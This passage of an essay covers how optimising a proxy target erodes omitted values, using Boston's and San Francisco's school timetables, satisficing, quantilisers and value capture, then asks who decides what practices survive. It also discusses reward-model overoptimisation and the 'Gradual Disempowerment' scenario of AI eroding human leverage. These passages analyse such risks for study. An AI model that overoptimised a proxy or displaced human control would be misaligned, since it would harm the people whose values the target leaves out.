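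One of his examples is a project to train an image generator to design inclusive public spaces. Participants, with 30 community organisations involved, proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons of pairs of images. People often judged two images equal, but the training method needed a winner, so the project used majority voting to pick one. The training worked by its own standard, since the trained generator beat the original in later comparisons. But a rating of "equal" might have meant that the images were equally good, that each was better for different people, or that people couldn't judge from a picture. In another project, a model learned to rate how inclusive streets were from photographs. It could learn to rate streets highly for looking attractive, whereas participants had also talked about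 acceptance and belonging.

These cases come from Mushkani's own research projects, and he presents them as illustrations rather than proof. He hasn't shown that the audit he recommends improves any decision. His criticism is still hard to answer with any of the three kinds of pluralistic model. Suppose the care home surveys its residents about which tasks machines should do, and trains a distributional model on the replies. The model might reproduce their opinions about washing, lifting and night checks perfectly, but a woman whose real complaint is that the home put her on a different floor from her husband will have had no way to say so in the survey.

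*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that the three kinds of pluralism cover too little of how people organise and contest their values in practice. For example, the nurse on the board speaks partly as a nurse and might answer differently as a taxpayer or a daughter, but a model that counts her as one vote leaves out those differences.

Every survey has to leave something out, and a home that reopened every category before each decision would never decide anything. Mushkani accepts this and allows designers to simplify if they limit what the system is for, explain their categories, record disagreement and let the people affected ask for changes. Some of this is expensive, and he warns that repeated consultation can exhaust people, especially if nobody pays them for their time. But the care home could address the woman's complaint cheaply by letting residents add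 their own questions to the survey before anyone trains a model on the answers.

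## What happens when the target leaves something out

A machine trained on the care home's survey might work against the woman who wanted to live on the same floor as her husband, not just overlook her. If housing couples together raises staffing costs, and the target includes only cost, the machine will separate more couples. Optimising a target tends to reduce whatever the target omits when doing so improves what the target measures.

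### Bus savings and family time

A school district can save money on buses by staggering school hours so that one bus serves several schools, but some children's days then begin or end at awkward times. Suppose the district has 10 units to divide between bus savings and family time, and the true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. Each extra unit of either is then worth less than the one before.

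| Bus savings | Family time | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The district's computer uses savings as a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what people care about. Moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) doubles measured savings but cuts true value from 4.47 to 3.16.

The proxy works well at first. A district that starts at (1, 9) and moves to (5, 5) gains on both savings and true value. After that, each further unit of savings lowers true value, but the savings figures keep improving. A few years of success with a target are therefore weak evidence that the district should pursue it harder.

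*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine's target includes only some of them. If the machine's changes to the world eventually settle down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could still reduce it a little to get more of something in the target.

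That result need not be a disaster. Two further conditions guarantee that optimisation eventually pushes true value below any level one cares to name:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. If a unit of savings were always worth exactly as much as a unit of family time, (10, 0) would be as good as (5, 5), and the machine would do no harm.
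- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example family time can't go below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16. If true value were instead the sum of the base-10 logarithms, it would be 1.4 at (5, 5), about −1 at (9.99, 0.01) and about −2 at (9.999, 0.001), and it would go on falling for ever smaller gains in savings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the target because the others are harder to measure. True value rises for a while and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

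According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the reviewers' concerns included how far the results apply to real settings. This concern is fair because the theorem is about a machine that optimises indefinitely, while a school district runs its program once a year. The theorem also doesn't show at what point harm begins.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one scoring program to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller programs to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against an imitation, the imitation's scores kept rising, while the original's scores rose and then fell. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with several others that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

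One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to have the machine hold everything outside its target constant. If it can, any gain in a well-chosen target is a gain in true value. But a designer who forgot family time when writing the target will probably also forget to tell the machine to keep it constant.

Alternatively, people can revise the target as they go. In the worst case this fails too, because the machine might wreck something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, so the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. But if the machine wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to respond, they can keep improving matters by targeting whatever they currently care most about. The district in the example would target savings while savings were low, and family time once savings passed 5.

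### Boston's buses

In 2017 Boston's public schools spent about $2,000 a year per pupil on transport, more than any other American district, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*. Ten employees planned the routes by hand. The district held a contest for a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe how their program works:

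1. It assigns pupils to stops within walking distance of their homes, using as few stops as possible.
2. It links each school's stops into bus trips, and drafts several sets of trips per school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides.
3. It picks one set for each school so that buses can move on easily from one school to the next.
4. It joins the trips into a full schedule for every bus.

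The third step matters because the best routes for one school may use a bus that another school needs. In the team's tests, drafting two sets of routes for each school and choosing between them based on their effect on the whole system improved the results by 20 per cent.

The program's plan needed 530 buses, compared with 650 in the hand-made plan. The district removed only 50 in the first year to smooth the transition, and saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, and pupils didn't have to walk further on average. The district had in effect held constant two of the things families cared about most, so the savings were close to a pure gain for them.

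### Boston's start times

Changing when schools start could save much more, since start times determine how many schools a bus can serve. The researchers estimated that with the best start times Boston would need only 450 buses. To avoid planning every route for every possible timetable, they scored each pair of schools by how easily one bus could serve both at given times. They added the district's other goals, weighted by policymakers' priorities, then changed the times of a few schools at a time until they found no further improvement.

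The existing timetable was hard to defend. About 74 per cent of high school pupils started before 8:00, although doctors recommend that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Under a 1990 policy, schools were supposed to take turns at the early and late slots every five years, but nobody ever enforced it.

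The researchers first considered giving people the times they wanted. In a survey, families and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Raising the district's satisfaction score by one point could require dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also returned fewer surveys. Maximising the recorded preferences would therefore have been very expensive and, unless someone corrected for the missing replies, would have favoured the families who already had the better times.

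Bertsimas and colleagues turned instead to goals that more people agreed on. The district's consultations had produced four main ones: more high schools starting after 8:00, fewer elementary schools finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education pupils, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. The district wanted to achieve all of them fairly. On 6 December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy based on these goals.

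The resulting timetable did very well on paper. The share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that about 54 per cent of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old times, no more than 39 per cent of any group started in that slot.

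The four goals didn't include avoiding very early starts for young children or limiting how much any family's day would change. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and finished at 1:15. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, 85 per cent of schools would have changed their start time, with a median change of one hour. Route Fifty reports that the team also took parents' preferences into account, but these were evidently given too little weight to prevent such changes.

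The model could have represented both omissions. It lets users attach a penalty to any start time at any school, so a district could have penalised a 7:15 start or a two-hour shift. The mistake was in the choice of goals and weights, so a better search program would have reproduced it.

The district published the times the day after the vote and withdrew them on 22 December. In a letter reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Superintendent Tommy Chang wrote that the times had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the withdrawal as a delay to give more time to adjust the weights and constraints.

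### Who objected in Boston, and who lost

More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents brought signs such as "Students are not widgets" to a committee meeting. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics there came from wealthier parts of the city. That fits the correlation with income, because families with good start times had the most to lose. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the team, said, "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture".

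But this can't be the whole explanation, because civil rights groups objected too. The Boston branch of the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights argued in a letter quoted by the Boston Teachers Union that parents of colour are more often in low-paid jobs with little flexibility. Those parents would find it harder to meet a child at 1:15 or pay for care until the evening. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the two groups add that distributing changes equally doesn't make them equitable. The district had equalised start times, but a cleaner can lose her job over a start time that would only inconvenience a lawyer.

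Families would also have paid for some of the savings. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports that officials moved elementary schools earlier to hold down bus costs, and that parents said this would leave them to pay for after-school care. If the earlier finish cost a family $10 a day, or $1,800 over a 180-day school year, the cost to fewer than 7,000 such families would cancel out the $12 million a year that the new times were expected to save. Other families would have gained from the earlier start, because a 9:30 start can mean paying for morning care. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that includes both the costs and the gains to families.

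Parents also complained about what the district had asked them. In the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, a group working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance acknowledges that most parents at the district's meetings supported later high school starts. But the district hadn't asked whether they would accept earlier elementary starts in return. The consultation reached about 10,000 people, which would have been enough if it had included that question.

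Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall if they had understood what it was optimising for. Some probably would have, but a parent can understand the aims and still be unable to leave work at one o'clock.

The withdrawal also hurt people. Teenagers kept their early starts, and disadvantaged teenagers were the most likely to start before 7:30. The teachers' union said the news would be difficult for many schools with longer days, which started at 9:30 and finished after 4:10, and for families who had looked forward to later high school starts. Classrooms lost money too, with estimates ranging from the $12 million a year above to "up to $18 million" in the researchers' first paper, though the higher figure may include savings from the new routes.

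Even the plan's opponents regretted part of the result. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, the two groups still supported later starts for high schools. A smaller reform could perhaps have kept most of that benefit, since the researchers had noticed that the district could reduce early high school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost. But with 85 per cent of schools changing at once, families had no simple way to accept one part of the plan and reject another.

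### San Francisco's "good enough" timetable

Two members of the Boston team, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried a different approach in San Francisco with the researcher Zhen Lian. The city's schools had as many as 18 start times before the pandemic. In UVA Darden's account of the project, Delarue, who now teaches at the business school, says the team wanted solutions that were "good enough" and wouldn't exceed the bus budget.

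They used a simpler estimate of transport costs, which let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They selected a few thousand timetables with reasonable bus costs and built a spreadsheet in which officials could tick boxes to add constraints and see the best remaining options. If a timetable had an obvious fault that nobody had thought to mention, an official could rule it out and look again a minute later, without waiting for a researcher.

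This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which people revise the target as they go, except that the officials made their revisions before any child's schedule changed. The district settled on three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. It also aligned the finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that their teachers could train together, a benefit that would not have counted in a search for the cheapest timetable. The new times took effect in August 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year.

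In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin argue that the key to this kind of project is limiting how much officials and researchers depend on each other. The San Francisco case is encouraging, but it can't show that their method made the difference. A state law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 by the autumn of 2022, so the district couldn't keep its old times. The pandemic had already disrupted families' routines and moved lessons online in 2020–21. And San Francisco's earliest start was 35 minutes later than Boston's, so parents may have had less to complain about.

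The follow-up survey provides only modest support. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff approved of the changes. But *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster that analyses the survey, reports only 6,304 responses. The larger number may be the number of people invited. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly better than neutral. Satisfaction depended heavily on which start time a school was given. Parents whose school got their favourite of the three times averaged 4.09, while those whose school got their least favourite averaged 1.84.

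According to the district's own page (SFUSD, 2022), the survey went only to elementary schools and schools that teach children up to about age 14, so it left out the high school pupils whose sleep was the main reason for the state law. Families had also lived with the new times for most of a year, and some may have adapted to them, as Anna did to the machine in the earlier example. Still, San Francisco put its timetable into effect. Boston didn't, so its cheaper plan saved no money.

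### Satisficing

In the 1950s, the American economist Herbert Simon gave a general account of "good enough" choices, which he called satisficing. He observed that people can rarely list every option, let alone rank them all. Instead they set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. They raise the level if acceptable options turn up easily and lower it if none turns up.

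Simon saw satisficing mainly as a way to save effort, but it might also protect whatever a target omits. In the example with 10 units, a computer with a savings target of only 5 can stop at (5, 5), where true value is highest.

But (10, 0) also meets the requirement, and a satisficing program might choose it if it came up first. Uncertainty makes this more likely. If bus costs are hard to predict and the designer asks for the highest chance of saving at least 5, the program will cut family time to raise the expected savings well above 5.

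A threshold therefore permits restraint without requiring it. In San Francisco, thousands of timetables met the threshold on bus costs, and people who knew the schools chose among them. A program that picked one of those timetables at random would also have met the budget, but it would have aligned the teachers' finishing times only by chance.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016) proposes a rule that limits how far a machine optimises for its target. The rule needs a source of fairly ordinary options, such as the timetables that experienced human planners might draw up. The machine ranks those options by the target and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If q is one tenth and the planners would produce 1,000 timetables, all equally likely, the machine picks at random from the 100 that best meet the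 target.

Under the rule, each timetable in the top tenth has one chance in 100 of being chosen, up from one in 1,000 under the planners, and the others have none. So no timetable becomes more than ten times as likely. In general, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected amount of any harm is at most 1/q times what it would have been under the planners. This holds even for harms that nobody has thought of, provided the amount of harm depends only on the option chosen and is never negative.

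Suppose that, of the 1,000 timetables, the one that saves the most money would be a catastrophe for families. A maximiser would certainly choose it. A quantiliser would choose it one time in 100 if q were one tenth, and one time in ten if q were one hundredth. Taylor also proved that if we know only how much hidden harm the ordinary options cause on average, no other rule with the same guarantee does better on the target.

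The guarantee is weaker when harm is common. If one in ten of the planners' timetables is harmful, the bound with q at one tenth is 100 per cent, which gives no protection. The rule also does little about a cost that rises steadily with the target. Suppose the planners' timetables save between 0 and 10 units, with every amount equally likely, and families get the rest. The top tenth of timetables save at least 9 units, and their average true value is about 3.75. This is better than the maximiser's 3.16 but worse than the planners' own average of 4.22. If the planners always stayed between 4 and 6, the quantiliser would average about 4.45, but mainly because the planners themselves were moderate.

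Staying close to ordinary practice also has drawbacks. Boston's hand-made timetable favoured richer neighbourhoods, and a quantiliser that imitated the people who made it might well do the same. It would also be unlikely to find very good options that people almost never think of. Planners working by hand would hardly ever produce a plan with 530 buses, so a quantiliser restricted to the best tenth of their plans would probably miss it.

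Repetition also weakens the protection. A district with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one in ten years. Quantilising therefore seems best suited to rare decisions where the usual options are tolerable and a freak result would be terrible. People who noticed what was wrong with Boston's routine could at least have improved it, and most of the other remedies here also depend on somebody noticing the problem.

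### When people adopt the metric as their own goal

In *Value Capture* (2024), the American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can stop noticing what a target leaves out. Their values begin as rich, subtle and still developing. They then enter a setting, often an institution, that offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to be healthier and ends up caring about her daily step count, or a student comes to university to learn and ends up caring about grades.

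In value capture, a person's own goal changes to match the target. In Boston, by contrast, parents knew what they wanted, but the target left it out. After years of reading a district's efficiency ratings, a parent who once wanted a calm breakfast and an unhurried child might judge schools by the ratings and no longer think about either.

Nguyen thinks institutions produce this effect because a large organisation needs figures that people far away can understand and compare, so it leaves out whatever makes sense only locally. A headteacher may know that a late bus ruins one family's morning, but a table covering 125 schools has no column for it. A person who adopts such figures as her own values is using measures designed for someone with different needs. Nguyen compares her to someone who buys clothes off the rack when she could have had them fitted.

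Some metrics help the people who adopt them. A teenager who starts recording his sleep may discover that he was exhausted, and publishing the gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods can make people care about an injustice they had overlooked. Simple goals can also be enjoyable, as they are in games, where a player can put the score aside when the game ends. The danger is greatest when people can't put the score aside because it determines their pay or their child's school.

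Nguyen's case rests mainly on argument and examples. Value capture would be hard to measure, because a person who has fully adopted a metric will report being satisfied when it goes up. That makes it a serious problem for any plan to correct a machine's target while the machine is in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people still know what they value when they revise the target. A district could test that assumption by asking parents to describe a good school day before showing them any scores, and by asking families who have just moved to the city the same question.

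## Who decides what stays

Parents can describe a good school day, but somebody else usually decides whether to act on what they say. In Boston, the school district decided, and it withdrew its new start times after parents protested. In other cases a union, a legislature, a church or a software company decides whether a slower practice survives. We can compare these deciders by asking whose burdens they see, whom they leave out, whether the people who lose can go elsewhere, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

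### Dockworkers and a six-year contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, and in October 2024 about 45,000 of them went on strike for three days. The union called the preservation of jobs "nonnegotiable", and its president, Harold Daggett, wanted a contract that ruled out even partial automation (Fortune, 2024). Instead, the employers won more freedom to introduce technology but agreed to hire new workers when they did (Fortune, 2025). Nearly 99 per cent of the members who voted approved the deal (ILA, 2025).

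The agreement, published as USMX's *Master Contract*, lasts until 30 September 2030. USMX is the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. The contract bans terminals and equipment that are "devoid of human interaction", along with remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. An employer who wants other new technology has to go through a procedure before buying it, unless both sides agree that the change is minor:

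1. The employer tells the union how the technology would affect safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity, and how many people would work with it.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate, and the employer can demonstrate the technology during that time.
3. If they fail, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle what remains.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator's decision is binding and must come within 30 days of the end of the arbitration.

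A full dispute can therefore take 210 days plus the arbitration itself. An employer who breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day.

The contract protects the number of jobs more than the way people do them. For example, operators may run new container-stacking cranes in the yard remotely, but each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once. According to an appendix, human operators with cameras and sensors can stack containers two inches apart as precisely as a machine. Even if they can, employers would still want to save on operators' wages.

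Port operators and shipping companies argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because ports also differ in their layout, opening hours and rail links. But if the operators are right, the delay is paid for by importers and shoppers, who took no part in the negotiations. Suppose full automation would save $20 on each of 10 million containers a year, or $200 million in total. Someone who buys a shirt from a container of 10,000 would save at most a fifth of a cent. Divided among 45,000 dockworkers, the same $200 million comes to about $4,400 each a year, so dockworkers have a much stronger reason to organise than shoppers do.

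The union has also accepted payment in return for lost work. Containers let people away from the docks do packing that dockworkers used to do, and in 1960 an arbitration board ordered employers to pay between 35 cents and $1 a ton on containers that non-union workers loaded or unloaded elsewhere. Employers still pay royalties of this kind, some of which top up dockworkers' wages. So the winners actually compensate the losers, which the Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't require. A royalty on automated cranes could do the same for dockworkers who mainly want to protect their incomes.

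### California's rule on firing

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027 to software that uses data to produce a score, classification or recommendation about people. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer who relies on it "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision and drop the system's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

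The required check could be thin. Bills heard in June 2026 called for an "independent investigation", but the final text lets the reviewer corroborate the decision using the same data the system used. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) cites a software developer who lost three weeks' pay after a data error led a system to dismiss him. A reviewer who looked only at the faulty data might have confirmed the mistake. The law also doesn't give the employee a right to speak to the reviewer before the decision, so it falls short of the hearing that the woman with the disability appeal would want. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* adds that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", which leaves the courts to decide how many employers it covers.

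That definition probably matters more than the outright ban. The state's labour federation, which sponsored the bill, cited a survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs. A fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the concern about unfair dismissal, but argued that the bill wasn't tailored to it and would discourage tools that can reduce bias. They also warned that a small employer's mistake could lead to a costly lawsuit. SHRM, the human-resources association, supported human involvement but objected to the paperwork and legal risk. The objection about bias deserves an answer, since a manager who overrules a fair system may be acting on a grudge. The law doesn't require human review when a manager decides alone.

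Opponents had already won a lot. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, and according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. CalChamber (2025) had estimated that the bill would cost between $524 million and more than $1 billion a year, even if only 2 per cent of workers asked to see their data. That estimate is of little use for judging the 2026 law, which gives employees only a description of their data, and only after the employer has disciplined or fired them.

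National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the new law also leaves out hiring, promotions and independent contractors. One of the cases the Assembly committee cited was an Uber Eats driver whom the company suspended after a facial recognition check, but the law would not protect a contractor in his position. An earlier version would have let workers sue, but the final text leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

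### Amish church districts

Among the Amish, a Christian group of roughly 400,000 people in North America, church districts of perhaps 20 to 40 families decide which technologies to allow. Each district has an *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules about dress, work and machinery. The Amish accept or reject a device based on what they expect it to do to the group, for example whether it will make neighbours need each other less or bring in too much of the outside world.

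The process often begins when someone starts using something new. If others are uneasy, the ministers may tolerate it for a while and watch how it affects the user's family and neighbours, on the understanding that he will give it up if they decide against it. Baptised members meet twice a year, before communion, to affirm the Ordnung, and a serious dispute can delay communion.

Many districts forbid a telephone in the house but let several families share one in a shed, and forbid members to own cars but let them hire one with a driver. Both rules, which can look arbitrary to outsiders, keep some of the benefit while limiting what the group fears, such as calls that interrupt family life or members living too far apart to visit each other by buggy. London and Mohseni might call this value refinement, because the district distinguishes between versions of a technology before accepting or rejecting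 it.

An Amish dissenter can argue for a change, wait for opinion to shift, or move to a more permissive district or church. A baptised member who keeps using a forbidden device may have to confess before the congregation. If he refuses, the church can excommunicate him, and other members then limit their dealings with him, which is known as shunning. The Amish baptise people in their late teens or early twenties, so members have agreed to these terms, and those who leave before baptism generally escape shunning. But Amish schooling usually ends at about 14, and someone who leaves may know hardly anyone outside the community. Women vote in church matters but can't become ministers.

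A city couldn't copy the shared faith that makes near-unanimity possible, but it could try a change with a few families before adopting it. Boston published school start times for a whole district before any family had tried them. Even so, letting one family use a telephone for a few months won't show what happens when every family has had one for thirty years.

### Companies that write rules for AI models

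AI companies also decide how models used by hundreds of millions of people treat contested values. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to act in ways that people with very different worldviews could accept, to help people on their own terms, and to be wary of making the world more uniform. On divisive political questions, the models should by default give balanced information and not share their own opinions. A pluralist would welcome much of this, but Anthropic decides what counts as balanced.

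OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI stresses users' freedom to customise the model and explore ideas, within limits meant to prevent real harm. Under one rule, the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI also concedes that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, though most people presumably never change the defaults.

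OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to let the public influence those defaults. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt they were given, and OpenAI had chosen the prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

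The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it is based on pairs of answers, as seems likely, random guessing would score 50 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the AI model was trained on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

Researchers, partly using AI, turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers considered. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It says public input is less likely to change the rules with the highest authority. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood their views.

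The exercise also concentrated on preferences that participants shared. This is a sensible start, and it can show a company where its views differ from nearly everyone's. But the harder problem for a pluralist is what to do when participants disagree, and OpenAI left that for future work.

### How the four compare

| Who decides | Whose costs they see best | Whom they leave out | Can the losers leave? | Can the decision be reversed? |
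|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union and port employers | Dockworkers' and terminal operators' | Importers and shoppers | Some shippers can use other ports | Yes, in 2030, or earlier if both sides agree |
| California's legislature | Those of organised employers and unions | Contractors and job applicants | Employees can change jobs, often at a cost | Yes, by passing another law |
| Amish district | Members' | Children, who live under the rules before they can vote | Yes, but they may lose family and friends | Yes, though habits may have changed |
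| AI company | Its customers' and its own | People affected by a model they don't use | Users can switch, but others can't | The company can rewrite the rules whenever it likes |

The last column doesn't show that reversing a rule may not reverse its effects. If the ports keep their crane operators until 2030 and regret it, they can buy the machines then, but if they replace the operators now, the skilled workers may be gone by the time the ports want them back. This is a reason to be slower to remove a practice than to keep it. But keeping a practice can also do irreversible harm, as when a city admits driverless taxis a year late and people suffer injuries that the taxis would have prevented.

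### Markets, votes, local choice and experts

The best argument for leaving such decisions to the market is that people who disagree can each have what they prefer. One customer can pay for a human while another uses the machine. This works badly when one person's choice changes what is available to others, as when a ticket office closes because most of its customers have stopped using it. The Amish worry about telephones is similar, since a family that stops visiting its neighbours affects them too.

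A democratic vote gives everyone bound by a decision an equal say, including those with no money. But it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and legislators hear mostly from organised groups. California's bill passed its final votes by 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate, but by then it had lost its protection for gig workers.

Local votes can satisfy more people than a single state-wide vote. Suppose 60 people in a state of 100 want human clerks in public offices and 40 want machines. A state-wide vote satisfies 60. If one town has 50 supporters of clerks and 10 of machines, and the only other town has 10 supporters of clerks and 30 of machines, separate votes satisfy 80. The other 20 have to accept the local majority's choice or move, and moving is hard for people with little money or with relatives to look after. One town's choice can also affect the other. If the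 town with machines cuts its taxes and attracts the other town's employers, the other town may soon have to give up its clerks.

Experts notice consequences that other people miss. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a huge scale, which the participants had little reason to ask because they judged one conversation at a time. But knowing the consequences doesn't settle how to weigh them. An arbitrator may understand what a crane can do and still have no special authority on how many jobs a faster port is worth. It also matters who picks the expert. The port contract names two arbitrators whom both sides accepted, whereas OpenAI's reviewers answer to OpenAI.

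None of these procedures suits every practice. Individuals can reasonably decide about a service that mainly affects them, and a town can decide about its own offices. A statewide vote makes more sense for something like dismissal, because an employee usually can't bargain over how her employer will fire her. Experts are most useful within any of these arrangements when they explain what people would give up under each option and leave the choice to others.

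### When competition overrides the decision

A body can decide to keep a practice and later be unable to afford it. The port contract covers the whole East and Gulf Coasts, so Savannah can't take Charleston's cargo by automating fully. But the contract doesn't cover ports in Canada or Long Beach, California. At Long Beach, autonomous trucks and cranes already replace human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. If shippers moved enough cargo to ports outside the contract, the union would have protected jobs at ports with less and less work. The ports are in a similar position to the two shops on a Sunday, except that no single law covers them all.

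*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It starts from the idea that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more kinds of work.
2. Firms and governments that hand over this work do better than those that don't, so even reluctant ones follow.
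3. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to respond to them.
4. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need many workers may use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

Suppose a government gets 70 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from taxing wages. A general strike threatens most of its income. If automated companies come to provide 80 of every 100 dollars, the same strike threatens at most 20. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost much of the financial leverage that helped make the government listen to them.

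This can happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in AI abilities. People might keep their formal powers. Under California's law, a reviewer who has to check 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If rival firms work at that speed, a careful employer will find it hard to allow an hour for each. The software will then in effect make most of the decisions, although a person will officially make all of them.

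*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption weakens them as forecasts, because a technical plateau or a disaster that led governments to stop development would halt the first step. It weakens them less as warnings, because existing systems may already be good enough to displace people from many decisions.

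Another objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and that obedient AI systems could help them notice the problem and organise. Pensioners have plenty of political influence without working, but they live in countries that still need their children's labour. Oil states offer a rough comparison, since governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often treat their citizens worse. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. If the comparison holds, a country would do better to strengthen its institutions before its government stops needing workers. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research, data, regulation and international coordination, and their argument does not yet rest on a measured trend.

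The economist Dani Rodrik also calls for restraint, but for different reasons. In a 2026 essay for Social Europe, he writes that he once took comfort in thinking people would still come up with the ideas and AI would only carry them out. Then his chatbot proposed a National Care Corps to look after the elderly, and turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh. He now fears that people who hand over intellectual work to AI will lose the understanding that comes from doing it. He compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which help at first and harm the user later, and recalls that Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

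Rodrik's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he offers little support for his prediction that the later harm will be disastrous. The experiment with Turkish pupils is better evidence, though on a much smaller point. Rodrik's idea that restraint requires commitment is still useful, because someone who sees that a tool is weakening her skills may keep using it every day.

He is writing about temptation, while Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about competition, and the two problems need different remedies. Odysseus could solve his with a rope and a loyal crew. An athlete who would rather compete without drugs needs a rule and a testing system that cover her rivals too. Similarly, a university could deal with much of the temptation to use AI by having students write some essays without it, but a port that wants to keep its crane operators needs competing ports to do the same.

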